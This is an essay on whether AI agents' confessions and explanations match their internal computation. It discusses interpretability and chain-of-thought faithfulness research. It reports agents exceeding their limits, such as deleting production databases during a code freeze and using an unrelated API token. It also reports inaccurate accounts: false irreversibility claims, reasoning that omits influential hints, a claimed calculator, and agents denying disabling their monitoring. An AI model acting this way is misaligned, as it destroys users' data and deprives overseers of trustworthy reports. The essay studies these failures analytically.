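# AI systems' reports that they acted without thinking, and whether these match their internal computation

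## What an AI claims when it says it acted without thinking

People often ask AI systems to explain what they have just done. Sometimes the system says that it acted without thinking, for example that it panicked, guessed, or did something it had not expected of itself. This answer may report what happened inside the system, or it may be a plausible story composed afterwards. Telling the two apart is part of the larger question of whether language models can introspect at all, and it matters to anyone who wants to use the explanation to prevent the next mistake.

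Most of the well-known examples come from agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them run commands, edit files or buy things. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on all changes. When its user pressed it for reasons, it wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. Another coding agent, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted a company's production data and then wrote "I guessed instead of verifying" and "I didn't understand what I was doing before doing it", according to the exchange Futurism printed. *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) describes a shopping agent that bought its owner 72 eggs and eventually wrote "I added them without any reason".

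These sentences combine three claims that need different kinds of evidence. The first is that the system wrote out no reasoning before it acted. Language models often write such reasoning, which researchers call chain of thought and which can also be called written deliberation. The second is that the system did no silent deliberation, which would be internal computation that goes through several unwritten steps whose results help cause the action. An action is non-deliberative if neither kind of deliberation about whether to act came before it. Taken literally, "panicked instead of thinking" means that the action was non-deliberative. The third claim is that the system was surprised by its own action. None of the three agents said this explicitly, but a Claude model came close in a laboratory. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic had planted the concept of amphitheaters in the model's internal activity,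 and the model wrote the word in the middle of an unrelated sentence, then continued "wait, that's odd".

A log can settle whether an AI wrote out reasoning before it acted, because that reasoning is text. Somebody could read the text, but the person asking may not be able to. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the company bills developers for reasoning tokens but does not show them. Anthropic returns its models' reasoning as encrypted blocks.

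Silent deliberation leaves no text, so the same delete command could come from a network that took the freeze into account or from one that did not. A report of surprise can be partly checked. In the technical sense, surprise is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave to a token that then appeared. A token with a probability of one half carries 1 bit of surprise, and one with a probability of one in a thousand carries about 10. A developer who saved the probabilities can calculate this number, but ordinary logs omit them. Even a high number would not show whether it had any connection to the model's statement that it was surprised.

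### How a language model acts

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, typically several thousand long, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings information from earlier positions to each token's position, and a small network then transforms the result at that position. The numbers computed along the way are called the model's activations, and one run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

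At the end of a forward pass the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, z. The software converts the scores into probabilities for the next token:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here T is the temperature, which the operator chooses. The lower it is, the more the probability is concentrated on the highest-scoring tokens. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so a reply of 200 tokens takes about 200 forward passes.

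The random draw that selects each token happens outside the network. Suppose an agent's next token has a 97% probability of beginning a question to the user and a 3% probability of beginning a delete command. The agent will start to delete in about three runs out of a hundred, although its activations before the draw are identical in all of them. The network's computation explains why deletion had a 3% chance but not why it happened in a particular run, and for that narrower question "without any reason" would be close to the truth.

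On its own, a model produces only text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, the code that assembles the model's input, runs external tools and repeats the cycle of reasoning, acting and observing. The model writes a tool call, a piece of text in a fixed format that names a tool and its inputs. The harness executes the call and adds the result to the text, where the model can use it in the next forward pass. When an agent deletes a database, the model's part is to write a few dozen tokens. It may become committed to the deletion at the token that opens the tool call, at the token that names the live database rather than a test copy, or gradually over the preceding page. Someone who asks "Why did you do it?" assumes a single moment of decision, but there need not have been one.

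Written and silent deliberation both use forward passes. In written deliberation, the model produces reasoning tokens before the tool call, and every later pass can read them. Silent deliberation could happen within one pass, as later layers build on the results of earlier ones. For example, the model might compute that a command addresses the live database, then that a freeze covers that database, and then that the command should not run. Silent deliberation could also span many passes, because results computed while the model was writing about something else remain available to it.

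When an AI says it acted "without thinking", the phrase has to mean that its computation did not include weighing whether to act, since every forward pass involves some computation. The description would fit a model that had learned in training to go straight from an empty query result to a command that rebuilds the table, however much computation that took. Where the boundary lies in a real model is an empirical question, which Anthropic's researchers have studied using the J-space, a set of internal patterns that dispose Claude to say particular words.

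### What a later explanation can draw on

When the user asks a minute later why the agent did it, the model answers by the same process as before, running forward passes over the conversation so far, which now ends with the question. The most obvious source for its answer is the visible transcript. A model can work out why it acted by reading this record, as any outside reader could, which is called transcript inference. The shopping agent did this openly when it wrote, "I can't find any note explaining why I chose 4."

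An AI can draw much more of its account from general knowledge. The text used to train language models contains many examples of people explaining their mistakes, and panic is a common excuse for a destructive mistake made under pressure. The text also describes how AI systems work and fail. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that training data include demonstrations of introspection, which give a model "a playbook" for behaving like an introspective agent whether or not it is one.

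The material that people most often overlook is the stored result of the earlier computation itself. In each layer, attention gives every token a key, by which later tokens can find it, and a value, which is what they take from it. When the model processes a later token t, it forms a query q_t, compares it with the key k_i of each token i up to that point, and adds up the values v_i in proportion to the match:

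output_t = Σ_i w_ti · v_i, where w_ti is proportional to exp(q_t · k_i / √d)

and d is the length of a key. Operators usually keep the keys and values in memory so as not to calculate them again for each new token. Above the lowest layer, they derive from the activations that the network had at the earlier token, after it had taken in everything before that point. An answer about the deletion can therefore draw on more than the words of the delete command. It can draw on some of what the network had computed while producing them.

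### Whether the earlier computation is out of reach

People often respond to confessions like Replit's by saying that the question was pointless, because a language model has no memory of having done anything. On this view, the model extends a text file, and a different model given the same file would produce an equally good explanation.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that bears directly on this view, using the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They fixed the words of a first exchange between user and model. While the software computed the keys and values for that exchange, they added the activation pattern for a concept such as love or death to layers 21 to 42 of the model's 64. They then removed the pattern, appended a fixed question about whether anyone had injected a concept, and measured the probability that the next word would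 be "yes". The visible text was the same with or without an injection, so a reader of the transcript could only have guessed whether one had taken place.

When the prompt included a document explaining how information travels through cached keys and values, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9%. Without the document, the probability rose only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The injection shifted answers to plain factual questions by less than 0.2 percentage points, so it had not simply made the model agreeable. It did shift answers to questions the model tends to get wrong, by up to 25.8 points, so some of the effect may come from a general disruption of the model's answers. But such a disruption would not explain why the team could identify which of nine concepts they had injected from the network's late layers much better than chance, although they never recovered two of the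 nine, cats and bread.

The claim that a model has no access to its earlier internal states is not true in general, because information about such a state can reach a later answer even when the text doesn't contain it. Whether it does depends on the prompt. This is just as important for interpreting an agent's apology, because a model can have the information available and still give an answer that doesn't use it.

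Nobody injects concepts into an agent at work, so its keys and values follow entirely from the text and the model's weights. An operator can discard them and compute them again from the text. Vgel, Vaněk and colleagues, the same team writing on the forum LessWrong, note that this makes no difference to the model when it produces the next token. The cache still adds something to the transcript, because it also depends on the weights. Even if no memory persisted in between, the model that deleted the database recomputes the activations that had a part in the deletion. An outside reader lacks these, since a different model computes its own activations from the same file.

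A model's record of its earlier computation is incomplete. The post *information flow in transformers* explains that each part of the computation can read only some of what other parts have produced. A layer computes its keys and values from the activations that enter it, so later tokens can read a result that first appears in layer 40 only from layer 41 upwards. The cache does not contain the final probabilities from which the software drew the token that led to the deletion, so a model could report that deletion had a 3% chance only by reconstructing the figure from earlier stages.

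In some common situations, the claim of no access is nearly true. In a new session, the model has neither the earlier text nor the cached results. If the user pastes in the old log, the model has the words again, but it now reads them after different text and as a record supplied to it, so its activations differ from those at the time of the action. Much the same is true after an operator shortens a long conversation. Companies offer this as a standard service, and OpenAI's *Compact a response* documents it. The model then continues from the shortened version and can base its explanation only on what that version kept.

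Deleted reasoning is the hardest of these situations to notice, because the conversation still looks intact to the user. OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models describes multi-step conversations in which the software carries input and output tokens from each step to the next but discards the reasoning tokens. For the company's open-weight models, *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers to keep the reasoning between successive tool calls and drop it once the model has given a final answer. An agent that follows this convention can consult its reasoning during a task, but not when the user later asks what went wrong. With Claude, according to Anthropic, whether earlier reasoning stays in view depends on both the model and the developer's software. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the model can build on reasoning from earlier turns when the software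 sends the reasoning blocks back. If the software drops the blocks, the conversation continues without them.

Removing the reasoning also changes the cached results for the text that remains, because a token's keys and values depend on everything that came before it. The system has to process the remaining text again, and the tokens of the delete command get the activations they would have had if no reasoning had preceded them. Neither the transcript nor the cache then contains any deliberation before the action, so the model may write that it acted without thinking when it had in fact produced several paragraphs of thought. Someone with the full log can judge better than the model whether it deliberated in writing.

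### What would count as an introspective report

Access to an internal state makes introspection possible but does not show that it happened. Lindsey sets four criteria for showing that a model is aware of an internal state. Two of them are that the model's description of the state must be accurate and that it must be grounded. A model that claims to know something it does not know fails the first. A description is grounded if the state causally affects it, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is accurate, but its description is not grounded if it is only repeating what it learned in training without inspecting its internal state.

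The state must also influence the description internally, not through the model's own visible output. In Lindsey's example, a model fails this condition when it infers from its own strange replies earlier in a conversation that someone has jailbroken it (talked it out of its safety training). Finally, the description must rest on a metacognitive representation, meaning that the model registers the fact about itself before or while it writes the description. Suppose a researcher stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love" and asks what it is thinking about. It begins with the usual "I am thinking about", and the stimulation supplies the last word. The sentence is true, but it fails this condition because the model did not represent the thought as a thought until the sentence was complete.

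Experimenters can test grounding more directly than the other criteria, by adding the activation pattern for a known concept and observing whether the model's reports change. Lindsey acknowledges that these experiments give only indirect evidence of metacognitive representations. It is therefore useful to define an introspective report as a statement that meets the criteria of accuracy, grounding and internality, and to treat metacognition as an additional requirement.

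When an AI says "I ran the command without considering the freeze," the statement could be an introspective report or a transcript inference. An introspective report would have been different if the network had in fact weighed the freeze, even with the same log. A transcript inference depends only on the log, so a second model reading that log would reach the same conclusion. The inference may well be correct, and it may even be the most useful answer for an engineer reconstructing an accident, though the engineer could have reached it without the AI's help.

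The sentence could also be a confabulation, a sincere-sounding explanation that does not come from access to the real cause. A confabulation can be true by luck. It can also appear in the same reply as an accurate report, so confirming one part of a reply does not confirm the rest. In Lindsey's successful trials, the experiment could verify only that the model noticed something planted and named the concept correctly. The model's added claim that the thought felt "overly intense" may have been embellishment.

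Lying is a stronger charge than confabulation and assumes that the model has more self-knowledge. To lie about why it acted, a model must have information about the real cause and give a different account anyway. If it lacks that information, a false account is only a mistake. The Replit agent wrongly told its user, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, that he could not roll the database back, and Lemkin later told Fortune that all AIs "lie". But the agent could equally have made this error because it didn't know the recovery options. Showing that it lied would require evidence that the model had the correct information and gave a false answer despite it.

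### The human evidence

These distinctions predate computers. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) notes that philosophers and psychologists still disagree about human introspection, and that some regard it as an elaborate illusion. Two lines of experiment have done much to shape the question researchers now ask of language models.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it could have played a part, nearly all said no. In other studies, Nisbett and Wilson compared people's explanations of their own behaviour with the guesses of outsiders who knew only the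 circumstances. The explanations and guesses agreed closely, even in their errors. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explaining a judgment often do what an outsider does, and pick a cause that seems plausible given what everyone knows about human beings. Comparison with an outside reader is therefore a natural control for a model's explanation of itself.

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch immediately in about 13% of these trials, or about a quarter by a generous count that included later suspicions. In the rest, they explained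 a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to a feature, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

Both results are compatible with people knowing some things about their own minds. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people can report much of their mental content, such as what they are attending to, feeling or planning. They denied only that people have much access to the processes that produce their judgments. Planting a concept in a model and asking about it tests whether the model can report content, but "panicked instead of thinking" describes a process and claims that another process, deliberation, did not occur. A model could be good at naming planted concepts and still be no better than the shoppers at explaining what it did.

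## Agents that said they panicked, guessed or had no reason

The evidence about the Replit agent, the Cursor agent and the shopping agent consists of screenshots that users chose to post, statements by the companies involved, and later events, such as whether the lost data came back. This evidence shows that some parts of the agents' explanations were true and others false. It doesn't show whether most of what the agents wrote about their own thinking was true, and nobody was measuring their activations when they wrote it.

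### The Replit database

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, had spent more than 100 hours building an app with Replit's agent. The Stack reported that the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. On the ninth day, the agent told Lemkin that the system had worked when he last logged in but that the database now appeared empty. According to PC Gamer's *'I destroyed months of your work in seconds' says AI coding tool*, it added that "something happened between then and now" to clear the data, but it did not mention having done anything itself.

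Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the question Lemkin asked the agent: "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent answered yes and repeated the question as a statement in nearly the same words. It also said that it had seen empty results from the database, "panicked instead of thinking", ignored the instruction to make no more changes, and run a destructive command without asking.

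80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes a longer statement in which the agent identified the command as npm run db:push, which changes a database's structure to match the program's code. The agent wrote that it had panicked when the database appeared empty, and that it had thought the command would be "safe" because Drizzle, the software that makes such changes, had reported "No changes detected".

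Other people confirmed the outward facts. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that the agent had deleted production data, the live data a business runs on. SaaStr counted eleven warnings to the agent, in capital letters, not to change anything.

When Lemkin asked about a rollback, which would return the project to an earlier saved state, the agent wrongly told him that the deletion was irreversible. Its stated reason was that the command had replaced the existing tables with empty ones. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and recovered the data. The Stack noted that Replit's quick-start guide said a rollback also reverses changes to the database. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, Masad said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". The agent had apparently inferred its answer from how databases usually work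 but presented it as a fact about this one. Lemkin told Fortune that in hindsight he would have challenged the agent.

Some of the press also did not challenge the agent's claim that the deletion was irreversible. Hackaday (2025) reported that Replit had no rollback feature that could recover the project, and Analytics India Magazine cited the AI's "own logs" as confirmation that the deletion could not be reversed. The agent's account of its motives spread in the same way. SaaStr wrote that the agent ran destructive commands after it "panicked" at the empty results. Several articles can therefore seem to agree about the cause when they all depend on the agent's own statement.

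The agent's two explanations do not fit together well. If it ran the command because Drizzle's message made the command look safe, it had considered evidence about the risk, which would be deliberation, though poor. If it "panicked instead of thinking", the message played no part. A full log would show whether the message appeared before the command and whether the agent wrote anything about safety in between. It could not show whether the message influenced the command or whether the agent panicked.

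Even the order of events is unclear. The agent said it panicked when it saw empty results and then ran the command that emptied the database. If the results were empty because the data was already gone, this command did not destroy it. But a query can also return nothing for other reasons, such as a connection to the wrong database. As The Stack notes, Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the whole sequence, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

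### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Crane, describes how an AI agent deleted the company's production database in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it found that a login credential did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It searched for an API token, a key that lets one program send commands to another, and found one in an unrelated file. It then used the token to delete the volume, which held the production database, in nine seconds.

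Crane writes that he then "asked the agent why it did it" but does not give his exact words. The agent began by quoting a rule, "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!", and added "that's exactly what I did". It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had neither checked whether the volume was shared with other environments nor read Railway's documentation. It also quoted a rule against running destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asks for them. It ended with a list that included "I guessed instead of verifying" and "I didn't understand what I was doing before doing it".

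Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume, and that nobody had told it to delete a database. The agent's admission that it acted without being asked is therefore correct. The agent also said that it did not verify the volume or read the documentation. A complete record of its tool calls would show whether it did. Crane published the delete command but not the complete record, though the sequence he describes includes no check.

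Other parts of the confession were exaggerated. The agent called the deletion irreversible, but 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that both Crane and Railway later said the data was back. The mistake was understandable, since Railway's interface at the time carried out such commands immediately and offered no way to undo them. The agent also wrote that it had violated "every principle" it was given. But the second rule it quoted is about git, and the agent had sent a web request to Railway. It broke that rule only by its own analogy, that deleting a volume is worse than the examples in the rule.

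The remaining claims are about the model's beliefs. A guess that the deletion would stay within staging implies that the model represented what the command would delete and got it wrong. "I didn't understand what I was doing" could describe the same mistake, or a model that never represented what the command would delete. Clearer labels on production volumes might help with the first failure, but the second requires something that stops the command.

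Crane presents the confession as "the agent on the record, in writing". In most of it, the agent compares its conduct with its rules, which a second model could also have done from the log. The word "guess" came from the rules, and the agent might have used a different word if the rule had been to always verify.

### The 72 eggs

In November 2026 an AI agent filled the investor Matt Smith's grocery cart from a photo of his shopping list, and he received 72 eggs. The agent told him it had put four cartons of 18 eggs "in the cart you checked out", so Smith had apparently approved the order without noticing them. Landymore reports that Smith demanded an explanation but does not give his exact question.

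The agent first wrote "I don't have a good answer" and said it could find no note explaining the number. It then suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in the photo. Smith replied that the list had no line for eggs. The agent answered, "Then I added them without any reason, and that's on me."

The contents of the cart confirm what the agent added. Its first answer about the cause was modest because it only reported the result of a search that someone else could repeat. The missing note shows only that the agent kept no written reason. The misreading was a guess, and Smith's reply ruled out the specific misreading the agent had described. The agent could still have read some other line as eggs, so it conceded more than Smith's objection required.

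The agent's last answer begins with "Then", which suggests that it was drawn from what Smith had just said. The agent had first reported that it knew of no reason, and now reported that there was none. As far as the exchange shows, it had learned nothing new about its earlier computation. An introspective report should depend on the state it describes, and that state had not changed between the second answer and the third, so Smith's objection explains the change much better than introspection does.

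Searching the agent's notes also couldn't establish that it had no reason. Random sampling of tokens might explain why it chose four cartons this time and would have chosen one another time. Even then, something in its input or training had made both eggs and that quantity likely enough to be sampled.

### How an agent could write this without knowing the cause

Lemkin stated in his question that the agent had deleted the database without permission during a freeze, so most of the agent's confession only repeated what he had said. His accusation did get the agent to admit a fact it had left out of its earlier message. But an agent that readily agrees with accusations will also agree with false ones, so its "yes" was weak evidence until Masad confirmed the deletion.

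The effect can build up over a conversation. Goedecke argues in *Do not yell at the language model* that a model keeps up a persona, a rough idea of the kind of person who would write its side of the conversation. Everything already in the conversation influences that persona, including the model's own replies. Once an agent has admitted one blunder, it is more likely to keep replying as an incompetent and remorseful assistant. Lemkin had asked the agent for an apology email on day eight, the day before he discovered the deletion. After it confessed to the deletion, he asked it for a score, and it rated the incident 95 out of 100 on a scale of catastrophe. The number was not based on any measurement. Goedecke advises users to correct a model matter-of-factly, or to return to the point just before the mistake and change the instruction. He bases his argument on how language models work and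 on the tone of Lemkin's posts, not on an experiment comparing hostile questions with neutral ones.

In a similar exchange reported by Slashdot, a user asked Antigravity, Google's coding agent, whether he had ever given it permission to delete all the files on one of his drives. The agent replied that he "absolutely did not" and that it was "horrified". It also explained that a command meant to clear a project's cache seemed to have targeted the whole drive. Anyone with the log could check that explanation by reading the command, but they could not check the claim of horror this way, even though it sounded just as sincere.

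But an agent can blame itself even when the question isn't accusing. Crane's question was neutral, at least in his paraphrase, and his agent was as harsh on itself as the Replit agent. The instructions to Crane's agent already had a scolding tone, though, and included an obscenity in capital letters. The egg agent also took the blame, in milder words.

AI companies train their assistants to be helpful and agreeable, so an assistant may apologize whether or not it knows what went wrong. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* links the PocketOS confession to earlier findings that AI agents can be sycophantic, meaning they try to please the user. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* asks how anyone could expect such a chatbot "to accurately apportion fault".

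The contrite style probably distorted the explanations, because the agents blamed themselves and left out other causes. Abdelwahab writes that the token at PocketOS gave access to everything in the customer's account, and that Railway's process for creating tokens had not made the options for narrower access obvious. The agent didn't mention any of this in its confession, or the lack of a confirmation step. At Replit, development and live use shared a single database, which SaaStr considers the biggest problem of all, but the agent listed only its own misdeeds when it described what went wrong. Afterwards, Replit began separating development and live databases, and Railway put a 48-hour delay on deletions.

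An apologetic agent can also be mistaken about the accident. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a user who asked Google's Gemini CLI agent to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked and destroyed the files one by one by moving them to a folder that did not exist. When the user asked it to undo this, it produced "a cascade of apologies" but repeated the mistake that had caused the loss, looking for the files in the nonexistent folder.

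In the human writing that models learn from, people who blame panic often tell a familiar story in which they saw something alarming, panicked, did something rash and regretted it. The Replit agent's list follows this order exactly, and training can make such a familiar story the most probable continuation. Nothing in the published exchanges shows that the agent was under time pressure, which often makes people panic. Checking whether it had an internal state resembling panic would require its activations, which nobody has published.

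The injection experiment with Qwen showed that information about a model's earlier internal state can reach a later answer. The accident stories and the apologetic style show only that an agent could have written these confessions without using such information. One Useful Thing's *How to Get an AI to Lie to You*, an older guide to chatbots, therefore goes too far when it tells readers that asking an AI to explain itself guarantees a lie.

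This still makes the confessions much weaker as evidence. A statement supports one explanation over another only if the agent was more likely to make it when that explanation was true:

odds after the statement = odds before × P(statement | no deliberation) / P(statement | deliberation)

Suppose an accused agent writes "I panicked instead of thinking" in 60% of the cases where it did not deliberate and in 55% of those where it did. The ratio is about 1.1, so a reader who began with even odds would end with a probability of about 52% that the agent had not deliberated. Nobody has measured these percentages for the Replit agent, though rerunning an incident many times is one way to try to estimate them.

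A false account is not necessarily a confabulation either. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had falsely denied something it had done (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

### Why "I guessed" may still be true

Of the three explanations, "I guessed instead of verifying" has the best support. Guessing ordinarily means acting on an assumption without checking it. Crane's sequence of events contains no check, and the result shows that the agent was wrong if it assumed the deletion was harmless. The agent could have worked this out from the transcript, but that wouldn't make the statement less accurate. The rule against guessing doesn't undermine the statement either. Someone presumably wrote the rule because coding agents do guess, and an agent that breaks a rule can use the rule's words to describe what it did.

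The more specific claim, that the agent assumed the deletion would affect only staging, is also plausible, because an agent trying to repair a test system had no evident reason to destroy the live one. If Crane asked his question in the same conversation, as his account suggests, the model could also draw on activations from when it issued the command, so its answer may have been an introspective report. But a careful outsider would have reached the same conclusion, so the claim's plausibility doesn't show that the model introspected. Abdelwahab reached a similar conclusion, writing that agents often fail to distinguish production from staging or misunderstand the difference. However, he was responding to Crane's post, which included the confession, so his agreement is not independent confirmation.

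The Replit agent may also have been right in a weaker sense. If "panicked" means only that it went from an empty result to a destructive command without stopping to ask, the word describes its behaviour reasonably well. It did not ask, although Lemkin's instructions required it to. But "instead of thinking" is a claim about the computation behind the command, and the agent's own remark about Drizzle's message is evidence against that claim.

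## Explanations of reasoning that did not take place

The Replit agent may have done more thinking than it reported. Language models also make the opposite error by describing deliberate steps that their networks did not carry out. The best-documented case involves a simple sum.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes "36+59=" with 95. Single neurons in such a model are hard to interpret because each usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, so the team trained a substitute for part of the network. The substitute has 30 million units called features. Only a few are active at once, and many correspond to something a person can name. For a given prompt, the team calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the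 other features and the final answer, then dropped the weak connections to produce a diagram they call an attribution graph.

The researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 to learn what the arithmetic features respond to. Some features responded to numbers of roughly a certain size. Others responded only to last digits, including one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9.

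The graph for 36 + 59 contained two parallel pathways. One estimated the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92. The other found the exact last digit. The final 6 and the final 9 activated a feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table, which activated a feature for sums ending in 5. Together these results give the answer, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. This method does not involve carrying a 1 from the ones to the tens.

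Because the graph describes the substitute network, Anthropic's researchers tested it by changing activations in Claude itself. When they suppressed the features for a final 6, the last-digit pathway stopped working, but the estimate of about 92 mostly remained. Claude then answered 98, as if both numbers had ended in 9. Suppressing the features for a final 9 produced 91, although by the same logic it should have produced 92, so the two-pathway account is a simplification. Claude also used the feature for 6 plus 9 outside arithmetic problems, to predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

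The researchers also asked Claude how it had got 95. It described the method that schools teach, saying it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9. The team checked that the features behind the answer 95 in this conversation were the same ones they had found for the sum alone.

Claude's explanation was partly right, since the network did combine the 6 and the 9 to get a final 5. But it left out the estimate and added a carrying step that the researchers found no evidence for. Claude wrote in the first person about what it had done, although "how did you get that?" could also be read as a request for any method that gives 95. A pupil who had never seen inside the network could have written the same explanation. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers explained their choice of stockings in much the same way.

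Lindsey and colleagues trace the mismatch to training. A model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learns to do arithmetic through whatever weight changes produce correct answers. Nothing in ordinary training makes the two match, although researchers have since trained models specifically to describe themselves more accurately. Jack Lindsey remarks in Scientific American's *Can a Chatbot be Conscious?* that humans may not know how they do mental arithmetic either.

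The tracing method gave the team satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then it captured only a small part of the mechanism, so the untraced part could still include a carrying step. But studies of other models have also found methods unlike the one taught in schools. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, and proposed that the models add by manipulating those helices. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes an addition module in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that operates on circular representations of numbers.

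### Working backwards from the user's answer

Lindsey and colleagues found that reasoning written before an answer can be just as misleading as the explanation Claude gave after its answer in the addition case. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot compute directly. In one version, Claude wrote that it was using a calculator, but it had none, and the attribution graph showed no sign of a real calculation.

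In another version, the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5. Claude's network divided 4 by 5, and Claude wrote that the cosine was about 0.8. The written reasoning went from the cosine to the answer, but the network had worked backwards from the user's answer to the cosine. When the researchers changed the number the user suggested, Claude's reasoning ended at the new number.

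Written working can also be accurate. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it computing the square root of 64, and its answer stayed correct whatever the user suggested. Both examples of working look equally competent, and a reader could not tell from either one alone whether it described the computation.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers can look for this kind of discrepancy without access to activations. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours one option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

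Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they put biasing features into prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the answers or a suggestion from a supposed expert. The features changed the models' answers, but the models never mentioned them in their reasoning.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test, using six kinds of hint, on reasoning models, which are trained to write at length before they answer. According to Young's summary, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so length was not a sign of completeness.

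Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The hints included claims that a Stanford professor favoured the option, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and that it came from an answer key obtained without authorisation. Models switched to the suggested option in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of them. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Models acknowledged the unauthorised answer key in 79.4% of cases, but their own supposed earlier answer in 35.5%.

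These percentages depend heavily on how the researcher measures them. A second method of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave 82.6% instead of 69.7%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's, a difference Young attributes to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Some of the switches may also have had nothing to do with the hint, in which case reasoning that doesn't mention the hint did not leave out a cause of the answer. Reordering the options without adding any text was followed by 186 switches to the target answer. The hint about an earlier answer was followed by only 650 in the same number of runs, so chance could account for a noticeable share of those.

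Someone who reads only the final answer learns much less. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the reasoning and the answers separately for words related to the hint. In 55.4% of the cases where a model followed the hint, such words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used them in 93% of its reasoning and in none of its 819 answers. The search was crude. It could miss a paraphrased hint, and it could count words such as "source" and "consistent" that appeared in the reasoning for other reasons. The difference still matters when users cannot see an agent's reasoning, because the agent may have written down what decided its action and then left it out of the explanation it gave them.

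Agents also get much of their information from tools, and their reasoning may be less complete about this information. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 models questions on which people disagree and evidence of what the user would prefer to hear. The evidence appeared either in the user's message or, in identical words, in the result of a tool call. It was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails and browsing history, from which the model had to infer them. The researchers counted how many of the answers that matched the user's preference came with reasoning that stated a decision to tailor the answer.

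In all 15 models, the reasoning recorded such a decision less often when the evidence came from a tool than when it came from a user message, by between 8 and 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed this gap by at most 7 points. The reasoning also recorded such a decision less often when the model had to infer the preference. However, only about half of the answers matched the preference, and an answer can match by coincidence. The researchers reduced this problem by keeping only questions on which the model had taken no firm position without the evidence, but some of the decisions that seem to be missing from the reasoning may never have occurred.

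Before the accidents, the Replit agent received empty query results and the PocketOS agent found an access token, both through tools. If Gema and colleagues' finding about preferences also holds for facts like these, a log of an agent's reasoning would be least complete about information that arrives through tools.

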